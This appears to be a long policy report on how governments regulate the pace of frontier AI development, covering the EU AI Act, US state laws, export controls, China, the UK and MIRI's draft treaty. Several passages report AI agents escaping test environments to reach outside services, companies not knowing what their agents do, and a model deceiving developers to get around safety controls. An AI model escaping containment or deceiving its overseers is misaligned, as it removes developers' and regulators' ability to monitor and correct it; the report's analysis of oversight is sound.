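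A model that a company keeps only for research would probably still fall outside the law. This gap matters most to the dispute over pace, because recursive self-improvement takes place inside companies, with models that outsiders may never see. A strict law on release could even encourage companies to withhold their strongest models for longer and use them to build the next ones.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

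OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the incidents before its powers took effect, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July. By late August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission asked the most advanced developers how they secure their models, give outsiders access for testing, and monitor the models after release. The requests were a preliminary step in which the Commission accused nobody of an infringement, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

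The Commission then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October the office's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had received further questions the previous Friday. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

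In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that companies' incident reports did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. At least one company did not file a required report. The Commission acknowledged in September, as Soares recounts, that OpenAI had not reported an incident in May in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A duty to report incidents does little when a company overlooks an incident or does not disclose it, and for now the AI Office relies partly on journalists to uncover them.

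Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December, or in January 2027 if the decision slipped. The same people suggested that the Commission could avoid the research exemption by arguing that the escapes showed a failure to assess risk during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was studying the answers. By early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, fined anyone or withdrawn any model, although some outlets had reported in October that an "investigation" was under way.

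Four months is a short time for a small regulator with new powers, and a hasty case against two well-funded companies could collapse in court. Before the AI Office's powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and they have more than 30 sets of answers to read. But four months is a long time in the AI industry. If Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year held, the best models gained four to five points on its index while the Commission was asking questions.

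### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws require less and cover fewer companies. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

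New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, now closely resembles SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the bar on release, which was similar to a clause in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed.

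| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | As in California |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risk, secure models | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | As in California |
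| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, within the EU | None in the statute | None in the statute |

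A company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. Even fines for several violations at once would cost it less than a short product delay, so fines alone cannot change a decision about when to train or release a model. The publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general might, as might evidence from the lawsuit that private plaintiffs could use.

One clause of SB 53 can affect the pace of development, because it makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. If the framework promises to stop at some danger threshold until safeguards are ready, as the Seoul commitments required, California can enforce that promise. But the company can avoid a violation by weakening the framework first, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The clause also gives companies a reason to leave firm promises out of their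 frameworks.

SB 53 handles unreleased models better than the EU does in one respect and worse in another. Its definition of a developer includes someone who has only begun training, so it doesn't matter whether a model has reached the market. But its list of reportable incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that injures nobody counts only on other grounds, for example if the model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. That deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could argue that an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face falls outside the list.

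Illinois goes further on checking compliance. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires annual third-party audits from 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have. Huxiu notes that the law lists development among its triggers, although its core disclosure duties still attach to deployment. In Huxiu's account, the real control before release is indirect, through the audits and assessments of internal use. An auditor can find that a company has not followed its framework but has no authority to tell the company that the framework is too lax.

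The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, and companies usually choose and pay their own. Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, address this problem. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI developers, with some protection from lawsuits for the developers they certified. That protection could encourage care more effectively than a $1 million fine, because liability for a disaster could run to billions of dollars. But under the original plan, certifiers might have competed for clients by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. AB 1405 began as a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a channel for reporting misconduct.

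### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The technology industry and the Trump administration have sought this override, called preemption, for AI since 2025. In May of that year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in the autumn.

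President Trump then tried to do the same without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked for a draft federal statute that would override these laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

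A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the threat depended on courts, money and Congress. The administration's main constitutional argument is that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were outside California. Publishing a safety framework is arguably less of a burden than rebuilding barns to comply with that ban.

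The order did not stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order, and Illinois passed its law in 2026. The order may have made states cautious about writing anything stricter than SB 53, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the industry's lobbying, which had already weakened New York's bill.

Supporters of preemption say that a model is the same in every state and that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones. This is a reasonable complaint about state AI laws in general, which cover subjects from hiring tools to chatbots for children, but it is weak against the frontier laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely copy each other, and their main duties don't apply to a start-up without a 10²⁶ FLOP model and $500 million in revenue. SB 53 even lets a company meet its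 duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that California accepts as equivalent. The states' best argument is that Congress has not replaced their laws, so preemption in 2025 would have left no binding rules on catastrophic risk. That argument would no longer hold if Congress passed a strong federal standard.

### Too weak, or a brake on innovation

Critics who want slower frontier AI development say these laws mostly produce paperwork. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, said information requests are a "necessary first step" but cannot enforce the Act on their own. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says even the power to withdraw a model has a weakness, because a company can say it has fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. Companies release new models every few months, so a regulator could win its case against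 a product that nobody uses any more. Pandit wants regulators to be able to demand specific precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

The Commission answers that Europe already has "everything in place" and now needs to apply it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees about the legal powers but thinks the AI Office lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them. Their argument about the legal powers is stronger than the critics', because regulators can inspect a model as an employee would, keep it off a market of about 450 million people and fine its maker €1.2 billion. The critics' case rests on what has happened so far, and a first interim order against a major release would weaken it considerably.

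Critics on the other side say the rules hold back useful technology. When Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. That month, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main obligations. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to worsen that dispute.

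There is some evidence that European law delays products in Europe. In 2024 Apple held back AI features there and Meta withheld a model that handles images as well as text, though Apple blamed competition law and Meta's main dispute was over data protection. Both decisions slowed adoption by European users but did not affect development in California. The AI Act may have the same effect. A company that expects trouble with EU regulators can release a model in Europe a few months late and lose little of its lead over rivals. The Act would slow frontier development only if access to the European market were worth more to the company than the months it would spend making the model safer.

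## Governments that put speed first: the United States, China and others, 2025 to mid-2026

The US government was removing reasons for its own developers to slow down while European regulators were gaining powers to hold a model back. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI and its reporting rules, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and suspend, revise or rescind it. Until those changes were made, agencies had to grant every exemption the law allowed. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

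Vice President JD Vance presented this policy at the AI summit in Paris in February, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He added at the end that safety concerns still had some importance, according to an edited text posted by lmmx (2025), *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*. But he declined to sign the summit's closing statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting from the summit for the Associated Press, saw a "three-way rift" opening over the technology's future.

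The action plan followed in July 2025. Its full text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is largely a list of obstacles to remove. Data centres would get exemptions from environmental review, faster permits and sites on federal land. Agencies would look for regulations to repeal, and would steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. (In December Trump went further and threatened to sue such states.) The Federal Trade Commission would reopen old cases to see whether they burdened AI companies. Abroad, the United States would sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, and deny the same chips to its adversaries.

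None of this requires companies to go fast. The administration makes fast development easier and relies on competition to drive it, so the policy needs no enforcement against developers. In the plan, the administration concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and promises research on interpreting and controlling them. It also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no evaluation result would stop a release.

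### The case for going fast

The simplest argument for speed is that delay harms people. If AI leads to cures, slowing it down means that some people will die before those cures arrive. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said that restricting it now would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, delaying it by a year would, as a rough estimate, lead to 600,000 more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay saves lives on average if it cuts the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 600,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the break-even point rises to about 1 in 270. Even then, someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce the risk by one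 percentage point should accept the delay. A supporter of speed has to argue that the year would barely reduce the risk, which is possible if developers waste it or rivals use it to catch up.

The administration's plan also weakens the argument from benefits. According to AGORA's text of the plan, the bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations and in fields such as health care, and not necessarily the availability of models. If so, much of the benefit could come from existing models. Vance's examples of AI at work in law, medicine and manufacturing do not obviously need a stronger model every few months either. Research is the exception, because a more capable model might find a drug that existing models would not, however widely they were adopted, and slower development would delay that discovery.

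Rivalry with China carries more weight in Washington. The administration's website for the *AI Action Plan* describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The officials who introduced the plan compared the AI race to the space race, and The Hill found that outside observers generally agreed it was real and worth winning. A country that leads in AI may gain better weapons and intelligence, and an economy other countries depend on. A country that holds back alone could lose all of these, which is the zero payoff for pacing alone in the race game.

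The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. The Civitas Institute supports much of the plan but says that AI, unlike the space race, is "not a winner-take-all scenario", even though being first has clear advantages. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy*, an essay hosted by CISAC, a Stanford security centre, describes the American lead as real only "for now". If both are right, the winner gets a temporary advantage that has to be won again with each generation of models, and every round carries risks. The race matters much more if AI systems soon do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow too large for anyone to close. Officials who take that possibility seriously have a stronger reason to race, but automated AI research is also the development that safety researchers fear most.

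The administration's supporters also argue that if the United States held back, someone less careful would take the lead. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model is a good example in their favour. In April 2026 Anthropic found that the model could identify and exploit serious software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences. By June it was expanding that group from roughly 50 to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). If a criminal group or a hostile state had developed such a model first, defenders would not have had this warning.

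But Anthropic could protect those organisations only because it delayed a wider release. A six-month lead gives a developer at most six months for precautions, and it adds no safety if the developer uses all of it to go faster. The action plan leaves companies to decide how to use their lead. It also treats the risks in American models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". If rivals follow that closely, partly by copying, each American advance also brings forward the date when a less careful actor has the same capability.

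Vance also argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation serves the public or the incumbent. OpenAI gave this argument some support in June 2026 when it called for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder pointed out in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* that such tests would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Suspicion of incumbents is healthy, but it does not explain the record very well, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, whose main duties would have fallen on companies of their size.

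### Slowing a rival by controlling chips

The United States does restrain the pace of AI development in China. It has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to the country since October 2022. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip there must apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and say who will use the chip and for what. Other departments, including the Pentagon, review the application. Officials start from a presumption of refusal for some products and decide case by case for others.

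The main test is a figure called total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800. Under the rules of October 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China required a licence if the chip scored 4,800 or above, or if it scored lower but had high performance for its silicon area. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to stay just below the limits.

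| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth | Position for China in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 TB/s | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 8 TB/s | Presumption of refusal |

The example training run in the opening section used 20,000 chips for about 52 days, with each chip performing at roughly the level of an H200. A developer restricted to H20s would need about 134,000 of them to finish in the same time, along with the power and wiring to run them together. The controls therefore raise the cost of frontier training without an agreement with the rival or inspectors on its territory. They do less to limit the use of finished models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where the H20 nearly matches the H200.

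The US government tightened its controls on these chips and then loosened them. In April 2025 the administration stopped unlicensed sales of the H20. That summer it agreed to grant licences if Nvidia gave the government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the United States. The January 2026 rule implementing this allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait, ship China no more than half of what it sells in the United States, and have the chips independently tested in the United States. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the country for testing.

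The decision is hard to reconcile with the action plan, in which the administration called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. Supporters argue that Chinese developers who rely on American chips will stay dependent on American technology, whereas a total ban would hand the market to Huawei. Critics answer that China will build its own chips whatever the United States sells, and that H200s would meanwhile ease its AI companies' worst shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on high-end chips. The critics have the stronger argument about pace, because selling a rival chips six or seven times as powerful as those it could buy before will speed up its AI development, at least in the short run.

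By mid-2026 few of the sales had happened. In January Chinese officials told customs agents that H200s were not permitted, Reuters reported, and then approved a first batch for a few large companies. Nvidia said in late February that Washington had cleared small quantities but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them. According to HotHardware, Nvidia's August 2026 forecast still assumed no data-centre revenue from China. Beijing had reason to hesitate, since it wants its companies to buy domestic chips and had security concerns about Nvidia's. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or shutdown functions, and the action plan's proposal to use location verification on exported chips would not have eased those concerns.

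Chinese companies also get computing power outside licensed sales. Smugglers have moved large numbers of controlled chips through third countries, and Chinese companies rent capacity in data centres abroad, which the controls mostly allow. Nobody has a reliable total. The controls have made frontier training in China slower and more expensive but have not stopped it, and Chinese developers have partly compensated with more efficient methods and distillation.

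### An American model under export control

The capabilities of Mythos Preview also unsettled the administration's domestic AI policy. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order giving the government up to 90 days to examine advanced models before release, but he postponed it. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, explaining that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*).

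The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified test of cyber capabilities. A model above the test's threshold would become a "covered frontier model". Its developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Mondaq noted that there were no criteria for choosing the partners. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as a basis for mandatory licensing. By early August an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

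The largest American developers had already agreed to some testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the government dating from 2024, and The Decoder listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as more recent additions. So the order changed less for them than the argument over it might suggest. Participation is voluntary, and a developer that takes part can release its model after 30 days whatever the testers find.

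Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a stronger power, export control law. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had gone on general release only that week. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse, and the government believed someone had found a way around them.

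Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities, and argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right about the danger.

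National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the US restriction on foreign access to these models the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted that earlier controls had covered the chips and tools behind AI. Extending controls to a model is a smaller legal step than it looks, because export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a remote user of a model can be anywhere.

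The suspension lasted about two and a half weeks. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had earlier resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of officials switching off its products again gave it a strong reason to cooperate.

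This directive was the most forceful restraint any government had placed on a frontier model up to then, even though it came from the government most committed to speed. It worked within hours, without a new law, an agency or a fine. But it is a seriously flawed way to set the pace of AI, because there was no published threshold and a company could not know in advance how to satisfy it. It also restricted access to the model, not training. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it may have slowed some research, but nothing in the directive stopped the company from building a successor. There was also some reason to suspect a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

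### China: development and security together

Chinese leaders say they are committed to both development and security, and they do not present the two as a trade-off. In practice, the targets are for development. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure adoption, and China has no comparable public target for the capability of its best models, so the American picture of two countries racing for the same goal is a little too simple. But DeepSeek and other companies say openly that they are trying to build human-level AI, and the state supports their access to computing power.

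Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared. Its thirteen points call for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. On safety, China proposes risk assessments, controls matched to the level of risk, and a shared testing system, but no limit on capability or computing power. Li also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and suggested a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The organisation he described would coordinate and build capacity, but would have no authority to inspect or punish laboratories.

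China controls AI at home more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. More than 600 services had completed the process by late 2025. The accompanying technical standard covers 31 risks, beginning with threats to the political system. Companies must test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Since September 2025, services must also label AI-generated content.

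These rules can delay a release. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. The regulator can refuse registration or take a service offline, so detection and punishment are much stronger than in California.

These rules hardly affect the speed of frontier training, however. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can train a model of any size, use it internally for research and submit it for approval only when it wants to offer it to the public. The rules on training data do affect development, because a company has to filter out sources with too much illegal material, but this raises costs more than it limits capability. A model that passes every political test can still be good at finding software vulnerabilities.

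Parts of China's approach may change. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of control over AI as a risk, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mention AI risk monitoring for the first time. But the framework is guidance, and the amendments state a general principle. As of mid-2026, the strongest limit on frontier training in China was the supply of chips, which was restricted partly by American policy and partly by Beijing's own decision to turn some away.

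### The United Kingdom: tests without a law

Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety, joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's closing statement. That month the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security. A month earlier it had adopted a plan to increase the country's public computing power twentyfold by 2030.

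The institute is probably the most capable government testing body in the world, and it took part in the weeks of testing before Anthropic released Fable 5, but it still depends on companies' consent. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has repeatedly put off a bill, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

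Ministers can argue that a voluntary institute gets better access than a hostile regulator would, and that a strict British law would affect few frontier developers because most are American. The suspension of June 2026 shows the weakness of this arrangement. British testers had examined the model's safeguards, yet British customers lost access to the model because of a decision in Washington. Going by the directive's wording, the testers lost access too. If the institute had found an unacceptable danger, it could have told Anthropic and the Americans, but it could not have ordered anyone to wait.

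### India and the demand for access

Many governments have no frontier AI developer to speed up or slow down. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. Their governments tend to worry more about being left without chips, data, skilled people or models that work in their languages than about AI advancing too fast.

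India has made this case most prominently. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint", and the state subsidises access to tens of thousands of AI chips for start-ups and researchers. India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and used "impact" in the title, where earlier summits had used "safety" and "action". Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. The declaration supports voluntary cooperation on spreading AI and sharing useful applications. It places no limit on frontier development, which helps to explain why the United States could sign it. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit.

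African governments have made similar demands. In a declaration at Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund for computing, skills and AI companies on the continent. These demands are mainly about adopting AI, and are compatible with slower development of frontier models. A country that wants a reliable model for farmers or clinics may benefit more from a year of cheaper, better-tested versions of existing systems than from another jump in capability.

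These governments still have reasons to distrust proposals for a slowdown. Licences and compute thresholds could keep American and Chinese companies at the top and leave everyone else as customers. Export controls already let supplier countries decide who gets advanced chips. But poorer countries would also suffer from a disaster caused by a frontier model, and would have had no say in the decision to build it. That is an argument for giving them a part in setting the pace. By mid-2026, China had offered them membership of a new organisation and the United States had offered to sell them its technology, but neither had offered them a say in how fast AI is developed.

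## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence, and how a ban would be checked, 2025 to 2026

By the autumn of 2025, no major government had proposed a limit on how capable AI could become. Campaign groups, which in 2023 had asked companies to stop for six months, now asked governments for binding limits, including a ban with no end date. One group drafted a treaty to enforce the ban.

### What the campaigners demand

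The first and mildest demand was the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what nobody may use them for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several leading Chinese scholars, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, also signed.

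Such different people could sign partly because the organisers did not endorse any particular red line. The organisers' examples include keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and prohibiting the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Many of the examples restrict how people use AI, so a laboratory could respect those and still train larger models as fast as it could buy chips.

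A month later another group signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Hinton and President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, thought no open letter on AI safety had drawn a broader group. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

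The statement does not specify who would decide that the two conditions had been met. Scientists could argue for years about what counts as a broad consensus, which may suit those who want the ban to last. It is also unclear which countries' publics would have to agree. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found 64% support for the statement, but a poll of Americans does not measure opinion in India or China.

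*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, drew endorsements from organisations with other worries about AI, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The declaration keeps the demand for a ban on superintelligence and adds others, such as off-switches for powerful systems and legal liability for the companies. A Pro-Human Assembly followed on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei published his call for pacing.

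The main groups in this coalition want rather different things.

| Group | What should stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Building superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, especially in Britain | Building superintelligence | 20 years, in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* |
| PauseAI, a grassroots protest movement | Training the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers can build them safely and under democratic control |
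| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Large training runs, and research that makes models stronger | The dangers are solved, possibly decades |
| Trade unions | Uses of AI that harm workers | No date; they want a say in how employers use AI |

The difference between the first and third rows matters most for pace. Under the Future of Life Institute's wording, a laboratory could keep training stronger models until somebody decided that the next one would be superintelligent, whereas PauseAI would stop the laboratory from training even the next stronger model.

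The unions are mainly concerned with the adoption of AI. SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly to make studios get actors' consent before using digital copies of them. The American Federation of Teachers, which also endorsed the declaration, trains teachers to use AI with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The coalition could split if governments offered a law that protected workers from today's systems but did nothing about superintelligence, because such a law might satisfy many union members.

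### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley founded in 2000, worked mainly on the technical problem of making AI safe until it turned towards policy and communications in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published the most detailed design for a ban so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents from arms control. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

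The United States and China would lead the new agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body under the council would run inspections. Other countries would join, under pressure if necessary. The central rules would limit training compute.

| Training compute | What a developer could do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Train freely |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Train only after US and Chinese inspectors on site approve the run in writing |
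| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not train at all, apart from approved exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |
| Further training of models that already exist | Use up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval above 10²² |

The cap of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the cap allows. The 2023 letter called for a stop at GPT-4's level, but MIRI's draft would prohibit anyone from training even GPT-4 today. Companies could keep running the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025.

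Scher and colleagues set the cap so low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms would make a 10²⁴ model more capable by the time a treaty took effect. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

Inspectors could enforce the cap only if they knew where the chips were. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. The country would give the technical body a register of chip types, quantities, locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

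The draft also restricts research, because a compute cap alone would not stop developers finding better methods. Governments would have to prevent work on stronger general-purpose training methods, on training spread across hidden sites, and on faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited parts of that work. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them. They say they are "not excited" about restricting research but see no alternative.

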